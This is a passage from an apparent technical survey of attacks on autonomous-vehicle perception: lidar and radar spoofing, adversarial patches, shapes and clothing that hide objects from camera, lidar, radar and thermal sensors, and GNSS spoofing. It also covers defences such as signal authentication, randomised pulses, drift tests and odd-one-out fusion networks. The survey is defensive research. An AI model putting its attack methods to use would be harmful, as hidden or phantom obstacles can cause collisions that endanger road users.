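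In one example, a real car 25 m away produced 238 lidar points. The attacker added 20 false points about 7 m behind it, and the fusion model, Frustum PointNet, reported the car at the false position instead of the real one. Frustum PointNet first finds an object in the camera image and then looks for a single matching 3D object in its frustum, so accepting the false object meant missing the real one.

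Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI data, against three lidar-only and four fusion models. When the real car was 15 to 40 m away, they could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases for every model. At 35 m, they could make about half of the real vehicles disappear for every model except EPNet.

A case counted as a success if any tested combination of point number and distance worked, so these figures are success rates for an attacker who happens to choose a good combination, not for a single attempt. However, the attacker didn't need to place the points precisely, since randomly scattered points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car. For nearly all the models, a successful attack needed fewer than 20 points on average in the best case.

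Existing defences also did poorly. One of them, CARLO, rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it. It missed at least 92% of the sampled attacks on every model it protected. An attacker could also use CARLO to hide a real vehicle, because false points behind the vehicle could make CARLO reject it.

Tracking over time didn't stop the attack either. Hallyburton and colleagues passed the detections to a Kalman filter with a chi-squared gate, like the one described earlier. They moved the false points a little closer in each of ten frames over two seconds. The model detected eight of the ten false objects, and the gate accepted them because each was close to the position the filter predicted from the previous ones. The resulting track predicted a collision about a second later.

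The physical evidence is more limited. The team showed that a laser could place points at chosen distances behind a parked car but did not demonstrate the attack on a moving victim.

### Camera-radar models

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models with eight alterations to the camera input and three to the radar input. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to everything in view. The camera alterations were blur and lens distortion, including motion blur like that caused by sound attacks on camera stabilisers. The radar alterations removed points, added false ones or gave points the wrong distance.

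The table compares one strong camera alteration with two strong radar alterations. Higher is better for mAP, and lower is better for depth error.

| Model | Measure | Clean, camera tests | Strong vertical blur | Clean, radar tests | 70% of radar points removed | 200% error in radar distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRN | mAP | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.530 |
| RADIANT | mAP | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
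| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.04 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| DORN | Depth error | 2.38 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.64 |

Blurring the camera image cut CRN's mAP by 25% and made Cam&mmWave's depth error five times larger. Removing most of the radar points changed each result by less than 3%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' design. Radar points are sparse and camera images are dense, so the models take most of their information from the camera. The detectors usually propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposed object. They also give less weight to radar points with low confidence. These steps filter out bad radar data, but the models have no equivalent filter for camera data.

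The fall in CRN's mAP probably understates the damage, because the team altered only the front-camera images and nuScenes cars have six cameras. As the alterations grew stronger, CRN's score levelled off near 0.353 for six of the eight types of alteration, and RADIANT's near 0.271 for seven of them. Each model thus kept about 75% of its clean score. Most likely, the models could by then detect almost nothing in front, and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. If so, the intact radar data did very little to make up for the altered front images.

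The comparison between the two sensors has other weaknesses. CRN's clean mAP is 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, so its results are comparable only within each set. The sizes of the alterations can't be matched either, because no amount of blur is equivalent to removing 70% of the radar points. Zhou and colleagues also tested no camera-only or radar-only models, so we can't tell from their results whether fusion helped.

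Their alterations were also generic, not chosen to do the most damage to each model. This matters most for the reassuring radar results, which don't show that camera-radar models resist a skilled radar attacker. Random false radar points resemble simple lidar spoofing, which camera-lidar models also filtered out well. False radar points placed in the direction of a real car might pass the matching step, as false lidar points did.

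### How much the attacker needs to know

Whether an attack on AVOD succeeds depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In Hallyburton and colleagues' test, AVOD resisted simple lidar spoofing more than 95% of the time. But an attacker who knew only the rough location of a real car could create false objects in nearly every suitable case. When Wang and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the network, small shifts in the existing lidar points made AVOD fail.

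Keeping the model secret therefore protects against some attacks but not others. It should help against optimised changes to the camera image, because Wang and colleagues found that changes calculated on one network did less damage to a second network than changes calculated for that second network. Secrecy doesn't help against the frustum attack, which relies on geometry that all single cameras share.

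An attacker may be able to defeat a fusion model by delaying a sensor's data without falsifying it. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 attack of this kind called DejaVu. Delaying lidar data by one frame cut a fusion detector's mAP by 88.5%, and delaying camera data by three frames cut a tracking score by 73%.

### Does the dominant sensor decide the outcome?

The damage from crude interference largely depends on which sensor it affects. The camera-radar models failed when the camera image was blurred but hardly reacted to missing radar points. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse in camera-lidar models, where random errors in the lidar points did much more damage than random errors in the pixels.

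An optimised attack can succeed through the sensor that a fusion model relies on less. DeepInteraction detected nothing without lidar and kept most of its score without cameras, yet a patch in the camera image still hid the target vehicle. Tests with noise or missing data measure how much a model normally gains from a sensor, but an attacker looks for inputs that give that sensor the most influence, and these may never occur in normal driving.

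Engineers therefore can't assume a sensor is harmless just because removing it has little effect. To check, they would need to attack each sensor separately, with changes optimised against that model.

### Does early or late fusion resist attacks better?

Published results differ on whether early or late fusion is more robust. Wang and colleagues found that, before adversarial training, early fusion was clearly more robust against whole-image attacks, but there was almost no difference in their other three tests. Adversarial training removed most of the advantage. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports that early fusion was notably less robust than late fusion in tests on video frames and on combinations of video, sound and text.

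Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "late". In the video test, the late-fusion network processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs, so a false output from one of five frames had only a fifth of the weight. Wang and colleagues' late-fusion model joined features and passed them through further shared layers, which makes it mid-level fusion in the terms used earlier. A false feature could still affect everything after the join. The tasks and sensors also differed, so neither result answers the question for vehicles.

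The six models that Cheng and colleagues attacked all merge raw data or features. If each sensor had its own detector, the attack would not have affected the lidar output, which would still have shown the hidden vehicle. But the system would then need a rule for choosing between the sensors when the lidar detects a vehicle and the camera does not.

A rule that accepts an object if either sensor reports it would defeat the patch, but it would also accept any ghost an attacker adds to the lidar data. A rule that requires both sensors to agree would reject simple ghosts, but the patch would then hide the vehicle again. This second rule might also accept a ghost in a real car's frustum, because the camera does report a car in that direction. Baidu Apollo's perception software, which merges the outputs of separate detectors, accepted such a ghost in a simulated drive and braked for it. Cheng and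 colleagues attribute this to the greater weight Apollo gives to lidar.

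## Can one object deceive several sensors at once?

One object can deceive several sensors at once, at least when the attacker can study the system beforehand and choose the location. In one test with a real vehicle and sensors, two small boards hid a car from camera, lidar and radar in 90% of the recorded frames.

The value of redundant sensors depends on how often one object can deceive several of them at once. Suppose one trick defeats a camera 10% of the time and a separate trick defeats a lidar 10% of the time. If the two succeed independently, the sensors fail together only 1% of the time. A single object that works on both might make them fail together nearly 10% of the time, and the second sensor then adds almost no protection.

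### How one object reaches different sensors

Each sensor responds to a different mix of an object's properties. Shape determines where a lidar's points fall and changes the outline and shading in a camera image. A smooth metal surface reflects radar like a mirror, so a tilted one can send the signal away from the receiver. Colour affects a camera image but hardly changes lidar distances or radar echoes.

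In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in simulation on 100 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. They placed small boards near a car, varied one property at a time and recorded how much each detector's confidence changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Property of the boards | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
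| Position | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Size | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Angle | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Colour pattern | None | High, from earlier work | None |

An attacker can adjust colour for the camera and angle for the radar almost separately. Position is harder because it has to suit all three sensors. The boards hid the car in 94% of scenes when the team optimised everything, but in 1% when it chose positions at random and optimised the rest.

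### Hiding an object from camera and lidar

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, altered only an object's shape. They started with a 3D model of something ordinary, such as a traffic cone, and searched for a slightly dented version that neither sensor's software would detect. In simplified form, the search minimises

average over t of [c(t(S)) + l(t(S))] + roughness of S

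where S is the shape, t is a random shift or rotation, and c and l are the responses of the camera and lidar detectors. The dents were at most 2 cm in any direction.

Such a search depends on how a tiny dent changes the detectors' output. Many lidar detectors sort points into cells, and a point is either inside a cell or not, so a tiny dent usually changes nothing. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation. Their method succeeded in all 100 scenes with the cone, compared with 8% for random dents of similar size and 9% for a search without the approximation.

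The team attacked detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two openly available self-driving systems that merge separate camera and lidar results by fixed rules. It counted an attack as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered the object.

| Test | Sensors | Altered object | Ordinary object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cone or bench added to 100 recorded scenes | Both | Missed in 100% | Detected in 100% |
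| Toy car added to 100 recorded scenes | Both | Missed in 91–97% | Detected in 100% |
| Full-size printed cube on a road | Lidar only | Detected in 1 of 108 frames | Detected in 84 of 99 frames |
| Printed cone at about one-seventh scale | Both | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Both | 100 collisions in 100 runs | No collisions |

Physical tests provide much less evidence than computer tests that one object can deceive both sensors at once. All 20 positions in the miniature test lay within a square that would measure 40 cm at full size, about 3 m ahead of the sensors. The full-size test covered only lidar because the team lost access to the vehicle, but it is still good evidence that small changes in shape survive printing and real laser scanning. By April 2021, Cao and colleagues had informed 31 companies of the weakness, and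 17 had replied.

### Adding radar

Radar can defeat an attack designed only for cameras and lidar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested an earlier attack of this kind, which puts a specially shaped object on a car's roof. The camera detected the car in 1% of scenes and the lidar in 51%, but the simulated radar detected it in all of them. A system that accepts any single detection would never have missed the car, while one that requires two of the three sensors to agree would have missed it in about half the scenes.

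Their own attack also targets radar. Each board combines a metal surface with a printed pattern. The metal deflects part of the radar signal that would otherwise return from the car. Radar software discards echoes below a threshold set from the background noise, so the attacker only has to weaken the car's echo. The printed pattern is an adversarial patch against the camera, and the boards add lidar points that change the shape the neural network receives.

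The team drove a test vehicle towards a black sedan, from 30 m to 5 m away, in two places. Small drones held two boards near the sedan. In a further test, the team disguised the boards as advertising and attached them to the sedan.

| Share of frames in which the sedan was detected | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No boards (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Boards carried by drones (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% |
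| Boards attached to the sedan (138 frames) | 6% | 1% | 0% |

With the drones, at least one sensor detected the sedan in 10% of frames. This figure counts any single detection, so a stricter rule would not have found the sedan more often.

The boards had a total area of about 0.25 m², perhaps a tenth of the sedan's rear, so most laser pulses aimed at the sedan probably still hit it. The lidar still measured a solid surface ahead, but the network no longer recognised the points as a vehicle.

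No sensor detected the sedan beyond 15 m. At least one detected it in 5% of frames between 10 and 15 m, and in 24% between 5 and 10 m. At 20 mph, the highest speed tested, a car that brakes hard needs about 6 m plus its reaction distance to stop, so a detection at 10 m might still prevent a crash. At 40 mph it needs about 23 m plus its reaction distance, so even a detection at 15 m would be too late to stop. When the researchers fed their detection results to Apollo's planning software, the planned path hit the sedan in both places, but the real vehicle did not crash.

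### Learned fusion models

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested learned fusion models, which Cao and colleagues had not done. In *AdvMTO*, they inserted a traffic cone with altered colours and shape into recorded nuScenes data. They also regenerated the cone in each earlier lidar scan that the models use. The table gives a model's average confidence that a cone is there.

| Cone in the input | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
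| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary in both sensors | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Altered in the camera image only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Altered in the lidar data only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Altered in both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The joint attack worked best on both models, but most of its effect came through one sensor. For DeepInteraction, that sensor was the camera, as in the patch attack described earlier. The team counted a cone as hidden when its score fell below 0.3, which happened for 81% of placements with BEVFusion and all of them with DeepInteraction. BEVFusion gave the ordinary cone a score of only 0.443, so a moderate drop was enough for it to count as hidden.

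Zhu, Miao and colleagues also compared how much each sensor contributes to a fused result under attack. Lidar accounted for 81% of the effect on BEVFusion. The camera-radar models tested in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* depended mostly on the camera, but radar accounted for 99% of the effect on RRPN, a camera-radar detector that uses radar to select the regions it examines. For a late-fusion method that combines finished detections, lidar accounted for 37%, the camera for 35% and radar for 28%.

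A multi-sensor object therefore matters most against systems with separate detectors, since one sensor is often enough to defeat a learned model.

Cui and colleagues also adapted Cao and colleagues' method to learned models. The adapted version hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of cases but from BEVFusion in only 3%. It had to find one shape for all scenes, whereas Cao and colleagues optimised a shape for each scene. Cui and colleagues were also comparing it with their own competing method, so for both reasons the result is not a strict failed replication.

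### Visible and thermal cameras

Visible and thermal cameras are harder to deceive together because they measure different things. A thermal camera doesn't register printed colours directly, and a warm or cool area may look no different in visible light. But both can register a patch's outline if its material contrasts with its surroundings in both bands.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used this to hide pedestrians from a visible-light detector and a separate infrared one. Their patches were white and heat-insulating, and a computer search optimised only the outline. For each detector, the search calculated

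d = (original score − current score) / (original score − detection threshold)

so that d reaches 1 when the person disappears. It then maximised the smaller of the two values of d. Adding them would be misleading, because values of 1.6 and 0.5 have a higher sum than 1 and 1, yet leave the person visible to one detector. With a simple sum, the patches deceived both detectors in 51% of test images, compared with 73% for the search based on the smaller value. Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size averaged 5%.

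In video of a real person 4 m away, the patches worked in 73.5% of frames from the front, but in 46.5% from 30° to the side and 57% outdoors. Each rate comes from a single 20-second recording, so it is only approximate. The two detectors ran separately, so the result does not show how a fused network would respond.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested fused detectors. Their clothing combines printed fabric with a metallic film that emits little heat. The materials conflict, because the film has a fixed colour and covers whatever is printed beneath it. An earlier design with semi-transparent films let 30% less light through and weakened the printed pattern. The new design gives each spot on the clothing either a printed colour or film, never both:

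spot = p × (chosen colour, body heat) + (1 − p) × (film colour, film heat), with p equal to 0 or 1

Any part of the clothing used against the thermal camera cannot carry the visible pattern. The clothing still hid its wearer in 99.6% of digital tests and 71.0% of physical ones, averaged over early, mid-level and late fusion and separate detectors. It was designed to work from all sides, whereas earlier patches worked only within about 30° of the front. The team counted any detection with a confidence below 0.6 as a miss, so a system with a lower threshold would have detected the wearer more often.

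Other designs handle the conflict differently. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) optimises a printed poster and a cold patch separately, then attaches the cold patch to the poster's back. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses printed colours, which can also change an object's infrared appearance, probably because dark colours absorb more sunlight and become warmer. If so, the effect should weaken at night. *MEC-Patch* (2026) bases its pattern on how strongly different materials emit heat.

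Weather limits these thermal effects. A surface with emissivity ε and temperature T also reflects heat from surroundings at temperature Tₛ, so its apparent temperature is the fourth root of

εT⁴ + (1 − ε)Tₛ⁴

with temperatures in kelvin. A film with an emissivity of 0.1 on a 33°C surface looks like 13°C when the surroundings are at 10°C, but like 26°C when they are at 25°C. If the surroundings are also at 33°C, the film has no effect.

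Hiding a vehicle from thermal cameras can also conflict with hiding it from radar. Metallic film reduces emitted heat but reflects radar strongly, so a vehicle covered in it may become easier to detect by radar. Tilting the surface can direct the echo away from the radar, but usually only for a radar in a particular direction.

### Military decoys

Military decoys combine several signatures to look real. A metal corner reflector returns radar waves towards their source, so a small decoy can produce an echo as strong as a much larger aircraft's. Designers can add a heater for thermal cameras and a painted shell for visible-light ones. These parts barely interfere with one another, which makes adding signatures easier than removing them.

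Making the signatures agree in detail is harder. A small drone with a reflector can match a larger drone's radar echo, but a camera close enough to measure its size would reveal the difference. A decoy is therefore more convincing at long range, or when the defender has no time to check again.

Russia has flown cheap decoy drones alongside armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine. If a crew fires an interceptor at a decoy, that does not prove the decoy deceived several sensors. The crew may have relied on radar alone, or fired because they couldn't rule out a warhead. Claims about how well the decoys work often come from the two sides, which have reasons to exaggerate or conceal the results.

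### What the attacker has to know and control

The driving attacks by Cao and colleagues, Zhu, Miao and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues all assumed full access to the model they targeted. An attacker might get this access by buying the same car or targeting open-source software. In Cao and colleagues' tests, objects made for one combination of detectors worked on another about 75% of the time. Some of these combinations shared a camera or lidar detector, so success against an unrelated system could be lower.

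Wei, Huang and colleagues needed only the detectors' confidence scores, but their search tried 30 shapes in each of up to 200 rounds. An attacker outside a car usually can't read its scores and would still need a copy of the system.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker chooses the road and simulates the victim's approach in advance. Their result held when the test vehicle approached from either side, when other traffic passed and when the drones drifted slightly. They did not vary the weather in those tests, and wind or rain could disturb the drones and the boards' reflections.

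A car collects many frames as it approaches an object, and an attack can weaken quickly as the distance changes. In Cui and colleagues' results on the camera-only BEVFormer, the altered cone scored 0.07 at 6.5 m, the distance used in training, but 0.60 at 10 m, where the model would detect it.

Independent checks would show how far these success rates carry over to other systems. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) argues that poor reproducibility has limited research on adversarial objects, and it proposes a common test framework. Its 3D-printed object deceived a physical lidar system but did not also have to deceive a camera.

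## How can a system tell that a sensor is being deceived?

A system can look for signs of deception in the signal a sensor receives, or it can compare the sensor's readings with those of other sensors. Engineers can write the rules for that comparison by hand or train a neural network to make it. Checks on the signal work only when the signal itself is false. A forged satellite signal may differ from a genuine one, but the light that reaches a camera from an adversarial patch is ordinary.

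### Power, direction and signal shape

Most published signal checks are for satellite navigation. Marata and colleagues sort them by the receiver stage at which they work, and the table follows their scheme.

| What the receiver checks | What a false signal changes | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total power at the antenna | Power rises | Poor against weak interference, including most spoofing |
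| Match between the signal and the satellite's code | The single peak splits or loses its shape | Struggles when a spoofer gradually pulls the receiver's tracking away |
| Direction of arrival | All the satellites seem to lie in one direction | Needs several antennas, which may fall under export controls |
| Computed position, clock and frequency shifts | Sudden jumps, or satellites that contradict each other | Slow, because the receiver has to finish all its processing first |

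Genuine GNSS signals are weaker than the receiver's own noise, so the total received power should hardly change as satellites move in and out of view. A jammer raises that power sharply, but a spoofer only slightly stronger than the satellites adds very little.

Direction is harder to fake. If two antennas are a distance d apart, a signal of wavelength λ that arrives at an angle θ to the line between them reaches one antenna earlier than the other, which causes a phase difference of

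360° × (d / λ) × cos θ

A receiver with two antennas can detect GPS spoofing by comparing each signal's phase at the two antennas, because the phase difference depends on the direction the signal comes from. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart (about 9.5 cm for the main GPS frequency), signals from satellites at 30°, 80° and 120° to the line between the antennas have phase differences of 156°, 31° and −90°. A single spoofer at 60° produces a difference of 90° for every satellite it imitates. To pass this check, an attacker needs several synchronised transmitters in suitable places.

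### Authenticated satellite signals

Cryptography lets a receiver verify that a signal is genuine instead of judging whether it looks suspicious. Europe's Galileo system has offered this since July 2025 through a service called OSNMA, which protects the navigation data, such as the satellites' orbits and clock corrections. It works by delaying the release of a key:

1. The satellite broadcasts its data with a short tag, calculated from the data and a secret key.
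2. The satellite broadcasts the key later. The receiver recalculates the tag and checks that it matches.
3. The receiver also checks the key. Each key, put through a one-way function, gives the key before it, and the chain leads back to a root key that carries a digital signature.

A receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the key, so a forger who learns the key from the broadcast is too late to use it. The receiver therefore needs to know the approximate time from another source.

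OSNMA doesn't protect the ranging code, which the receiver uses to measure its distance to each satellite, so a spoofer could in principle broadcast genuine data with false timing. Galileo is adding a second service, SAS, to close this gap. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The satellite encrypts the ranging code on one of its signals. A public server supplies short stretches of this code in advance, up to 16 ms long, but each is itself encrypted with an OSNMA key that the satellites broadcast only afterwards. The receiver records the radio signal at the right moment, waits for the key, decrypts the stretch and looks for it in the recording. The time at which the stretch appears gives an authenticated range.

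The wait is at least 10 seconds, and a new key comes only every 30 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 m in 10 seconds.

SAS is not yet operational. Only two satellites transmit it, on opposite sides of the same orbit, so a receiver can see at most one at a time, and it needs four to work out its position. A receiver at a known location needs only one satellite to work out the time, and Galan-Figueras and colleagues did this with recordings made near Leuven, Belgium, in summer 2026. They took the orbit data and the keys from the internet, not from the satellite signals. With a single satellite, they also couldn't separate the receiver's clock error from errors in the satellite's orbit or delays in the atmosphere.

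Their method assumes that nobody can forge the encrypted code before its transmission. It doesn't cover advanced replay attacks, in which the code is genuine but late. To detect those, Galan-Figueras and colleagues suggest looking for unusual power or for traces of the direct signal beneath the replayed one. The older signal checks are therefore still needed alongside authentication.

### Unpredictable radar and lidar pulses

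A radar or lidar can expose false echoes by varying its signal in a way an attacker may not be able to predict. For example, an attacker might time laser pulses to match a lidar's regular firing interval, so that false points appear 20 m away. If the lidar shifts each of its own pulses at random by up to 100 nanoseconds either way, the false points scatter between 5 and 35 m and no longer form an object.

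The sensor can also skip pulses at random and listen during the gaps. Any echo of a pulse it never sent must be false. If a radar skips 10% of its pulses, an attacker who transmits on schedule has about a 1% chance of getting through 44 scheduled pulses without transmitting in a gap (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01).

An attacker who waits for each pulse and returns a copy passes both tests, since the copy has the right timing and markings. But this attacker can't make a false object appear closer than the attacker's own transmitter. Random pulses therefore protect best against false obstacles just ahead of a car, and less well against a jammer that slowly pulls a radar track away from an aircraft. Passive sensors such as cameras can't use this defense because they emit no signal to vary.

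### How accumulated tests catch a slow drift

The single-step gate passes slow drifts because it judges each reading separately. Suppose spoofed readings move sideways by a distance r each time, and the Kalman filter has no other source of position. The filter keeps pace when its correction Kν equals r, so the average innovation settles at

ν = r / K

In the confident filter from the earlier example, K is 0.2 and the innovation has a standard deviation of 11.2 cm. A drift of 1.1 cm per reading gives an average innovation of 5.6 cm, or half a standard deviation. The gate accepts about 92% of these readings, compared with 95% of genuine ones.

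Over many readings, the same drift becomes visible. There are two simple ways to accumulate n innovations, each with variance S:

- sum of squares = Σ ν² / S
- signed sum = Σ ν / √(nS)

If both tests are set to give false alarms 0.1% of the time, then over 100 readings the sum of squares detects this drift about 9% of the time and the signed sum 96%. The signed sum does better because random errors partly cancel in it while errors in a constant direction add up, and squaring discards the direction. The sum of squares is more useful when the direction is unknown or when an attack pushes different measurements in different directions.

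Accumulation takes time, and after 100 readings the false position has moved 1.1 m, more than the 0.895 m that Shen and colleagues calculated would take a car off a local road.

A fixed window also dilutes an attack with honest readings from before it began. A cumulative sum avoids this by restarting whenever the evidence runs out:

c = max(0, previous c + ν / √S − k)

The system raises an alarm when the sum c passes a limit. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and a second sum with the sign of ν reversed detects drifts in the other direction.

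### Checking GPS against lidar

GPS may also gain authenticated ranges through Chimera, a scheme the US Air Force Research Laboratory has proposed. It hides encrypted markers in the ranging code, and receivers can verify these markers afterwards. A receiver with a secure internet connection could do this every 1.5 or 6 seconds, but one without a connection would have to wait three minutes.

Dai, Mina and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication*, used lidar to cover the three-minute gap. Their method compares successive lidar scans to estimate how the vehicle has moved. It then finds the path over the last ten seconds that best fits both the lidar movements and the GPS ranges, by minimising

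Σ (GPS range error / 7 m)² + Σ (lidar movement error, scaled by its uncertainty)²

This is a factor graph. The unknowns are the vehicle's positions and orientations at many moments, and each measurement links one or two of them. The method also uses the first sum to test for spoofing. If the sum is larger than normal GPS errors would explain, the method recalculates the path without GPS and ignores GPS until the next authentication.

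The team used real lidar recordings from four drives in the KITTI dataset, with simulated GPS ranges that had no clock errors. The false position started to drift after 100 seconds, at 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s. At 1 m/s, the method detected the attack in all ten runs, after 11.2 seconds on average, when the false position had moved about 11 m.

Detecting the attack did not restore an accurate position. Errors stayed under 5 m before the attack. Lidar measures movement, not location, so its errors grow, and lidar alone was off by 100 m or more after 200 seconds. The method always did better than lidar alone because it could use GPS until the attack. When window lengths were compared under spoofing, the ten-second window still gave maximum errors of 34 to 106 m, depending on the drive, which is accurate enough to identify the car's district but not its lane.

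False alarms were also a problem because after each one the vehicle had to navigate without GPS for up to three minutes. Without an attack, 15 of 18,000 tests gave a false alarm, slightly below the 0.1% target, but these alarms occurred in 9 of 100 drives. Each update also took between 1.1 and 2.6 seconds to compute, longer than the one second of driving it covered.

### Checking GNSS against Wi-Fi and mobile networks

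A phone can estimate its position from nearby Wi-Fi and mobile transmitters. In *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) built a detector that uses these positions and the phone's motion sensors. For each source, the detector fits a smooth path to the last 15 positions, keeping the path consistent with the measured speed and acceleration. The scatter around each path shows how uncertain that source is. The detector then combines the paths, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, and raises an alarm if the GNSS position is unusually far from the result. After an alarm, it leaves the GNSS position out of later calculations so that false positions don't build up in the comparison.

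They tested it under two very different sets of conditions. The detection rates in the table are for the version that used only network positions, and the recovered positions are for the version that also used motion sensors.

| | Simulated attacks on city drives | Real false signals, phones in a Norwegian village |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network positions | Simulated, about one per second | Real, typically one every 3 to 10 seconds |
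| Detection at 5% false alarms | 81% | 36% |
| Detection at 15% false alarms | 96% | 54% |
| Median error of the spoofed GNSS position | 22 m | 170 m |
| Median error of the recovered position | 1.9 m | 36 m |
| Mean error of the recovered position | 2.9 m | 261 m |

The simulated attacks came from the study of Baidu Apollo, and the real ones from Jammertest 2024. Adding motion sensors raised detection in the city drives to 88% at a 5% false alarm rate. In the village, the phones sometimes had no network position for long stretches, and the detector then missed most of the attack. This is why the mean error there is so much larger than the median. The village results are the better guide to rural use, but they don't show how well the detector would work against real signals in a city.

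Both sets of results assume that the attacker leaves the other sources alone. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, dropped this assumption and falsified a phone's GNSS and Wi-Fi positions together. The map application's combined position followed the false ones. The application also tended to follow a spoofed GNSS position even when the network position contradicted it. When GNSS was jammed, applications fell back on Wi-Fi, often without telling the user.

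One countermeasure calculates positions from many subsets of the available signals and looks for inconsistencies among them. Its reported detection performance is up to 62% better than that of the methods used for comparison. It doesn't require advance knowledge of which source is reliable, but enough reliable signals have to remain.

### Comparing speed and shape

Position is the easiest quantity to compare between sensors, but other quantities sometimes reveal more. If a jammer delays a radar's echoes so that an aircraft seems to recede at 20 m/s but doesn't change their frequency, the radar's distance measurements contradict the speed it measures from that frequency. If the jammer also shifts the frequency to match, detecting the deception requires a second sensor.

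A camera can provide one through an object's size. An object that spans an angle θ (in radians) at distance R has a width of

W = R × θ

In the frustum attack described earlier, the attacker put lidar points about 7 m behind a real car that was 25 m away. A car 1.8 m wide spans 0.072 radians at that distance. At 32 m, the same angle implies a width of 2.3 m, which is too wide for an ordinary car. Points only 1 m behind the car would imply a width of 1.87 m, which no realistic test would reject.

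Changes in apparent size are often more useful, because the system doesn't need to know the object's true width. An object that approaches from 30 m to 20 m should look 1.5 times as wide. If lidar shows this approach but the object's width in the camera image stays the same, one of the sensors is wrong.

As with any contradiction between sensors, the cause may also be that the software has matched the wrong objects.

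### The odd-one-out network

Comparisons designed by hand need a quantity that both sensors measure, such as distance or width. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposes an "odd-one-out network" that learns what to compare in order to find the modality that doesn't fit with the rest.

With three modalities, the network takes the features from all three and outputs four probabilities: o₁, o₂ and o₃ that an attacker has altered modality 1, 2 or 3, and o₀ that all are clean. The model also has four small fusion networks. One, e₀, uses all the modalities, and each of the others leaves one out. The final features are

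o₀e₀ + o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃

where e₁ ignores modality 1, and so on. If the network gives a 90% probability that the camera is the attacked modality, the fusion without the camera gets 90% of the weight. The camera still enters the other 10%.

During training, the researchers attacked one modality at a time, designing each attack against the current version of the whole model. They trained the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked modality and the fusion networks to give the right answer despite the attack. They left the encoders unchanged, so on one task they had to train only about 3% of the model's parameters.

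That task was to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI from camera images, lidar depth and depth calculated from a stereo pair of cameras. The table gives average precision for cars, as a percentage.

| Model | Clean | Camera image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Gating, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
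| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Separate models without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The last row shows the stricter test from earlier sections. Odd-one-out comes within about 5 points of it but loses about 3 points on clean data.

The method did less well on the other two tasks. One was to recognise kitchen actions from pictures, motion and sound. Ordinary fusion's score fell from 30.2% to zero under any single attack, while odd-one-out scored between 16.8% and 22.1%. The other was to judge from video, sound and text whether film reviewers' comments were positive. When the text was attacked, odd-one-out scored 66.1%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary fusion.

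The detection rates explain much of the difference. On KITTI, the network identified the attacked modality at least 93.5% of the time. It wrongly reported an attack on 3.8% of clean KITTI inputs, compared with 33.2% of clean inputs from the kitchen videos. The three KITTI inputs largely duplicate one another, whereas a sound and a picture of the same action have less in common. Comparing features worked better in nearly every case than comparing each modality's separate outputs, such as box positions.

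The KITTI result is less reassuring than it looks because two of the three inputs come from cameras. The team altered the picture but left the stereo depth intact, which is possible in software. A patch on a real car would also appear in the stereo images and might change both camera-based inputs, which would then outnumber the third.

The attackers in these tests had full access to the model, including the odd-one-out network, and adjusted their changes in ten steps to try to defeat the whole model. Such a test gives much better evidence than one against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. But the team that designed the defence also designed the attacks, and a search with more steps or several starting points might find stronger attacks. The tests did not cover physical attacks or attacks on two modalities at once.

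### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of attacked minutes and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of honest ones, and an attacker is active in one minute out of 10,000. In a million minutes:

- 100 are under attack, and the monitor detects 99 of them
- 999,900 are honest, and the monitor gives a false alarm in about 1,000

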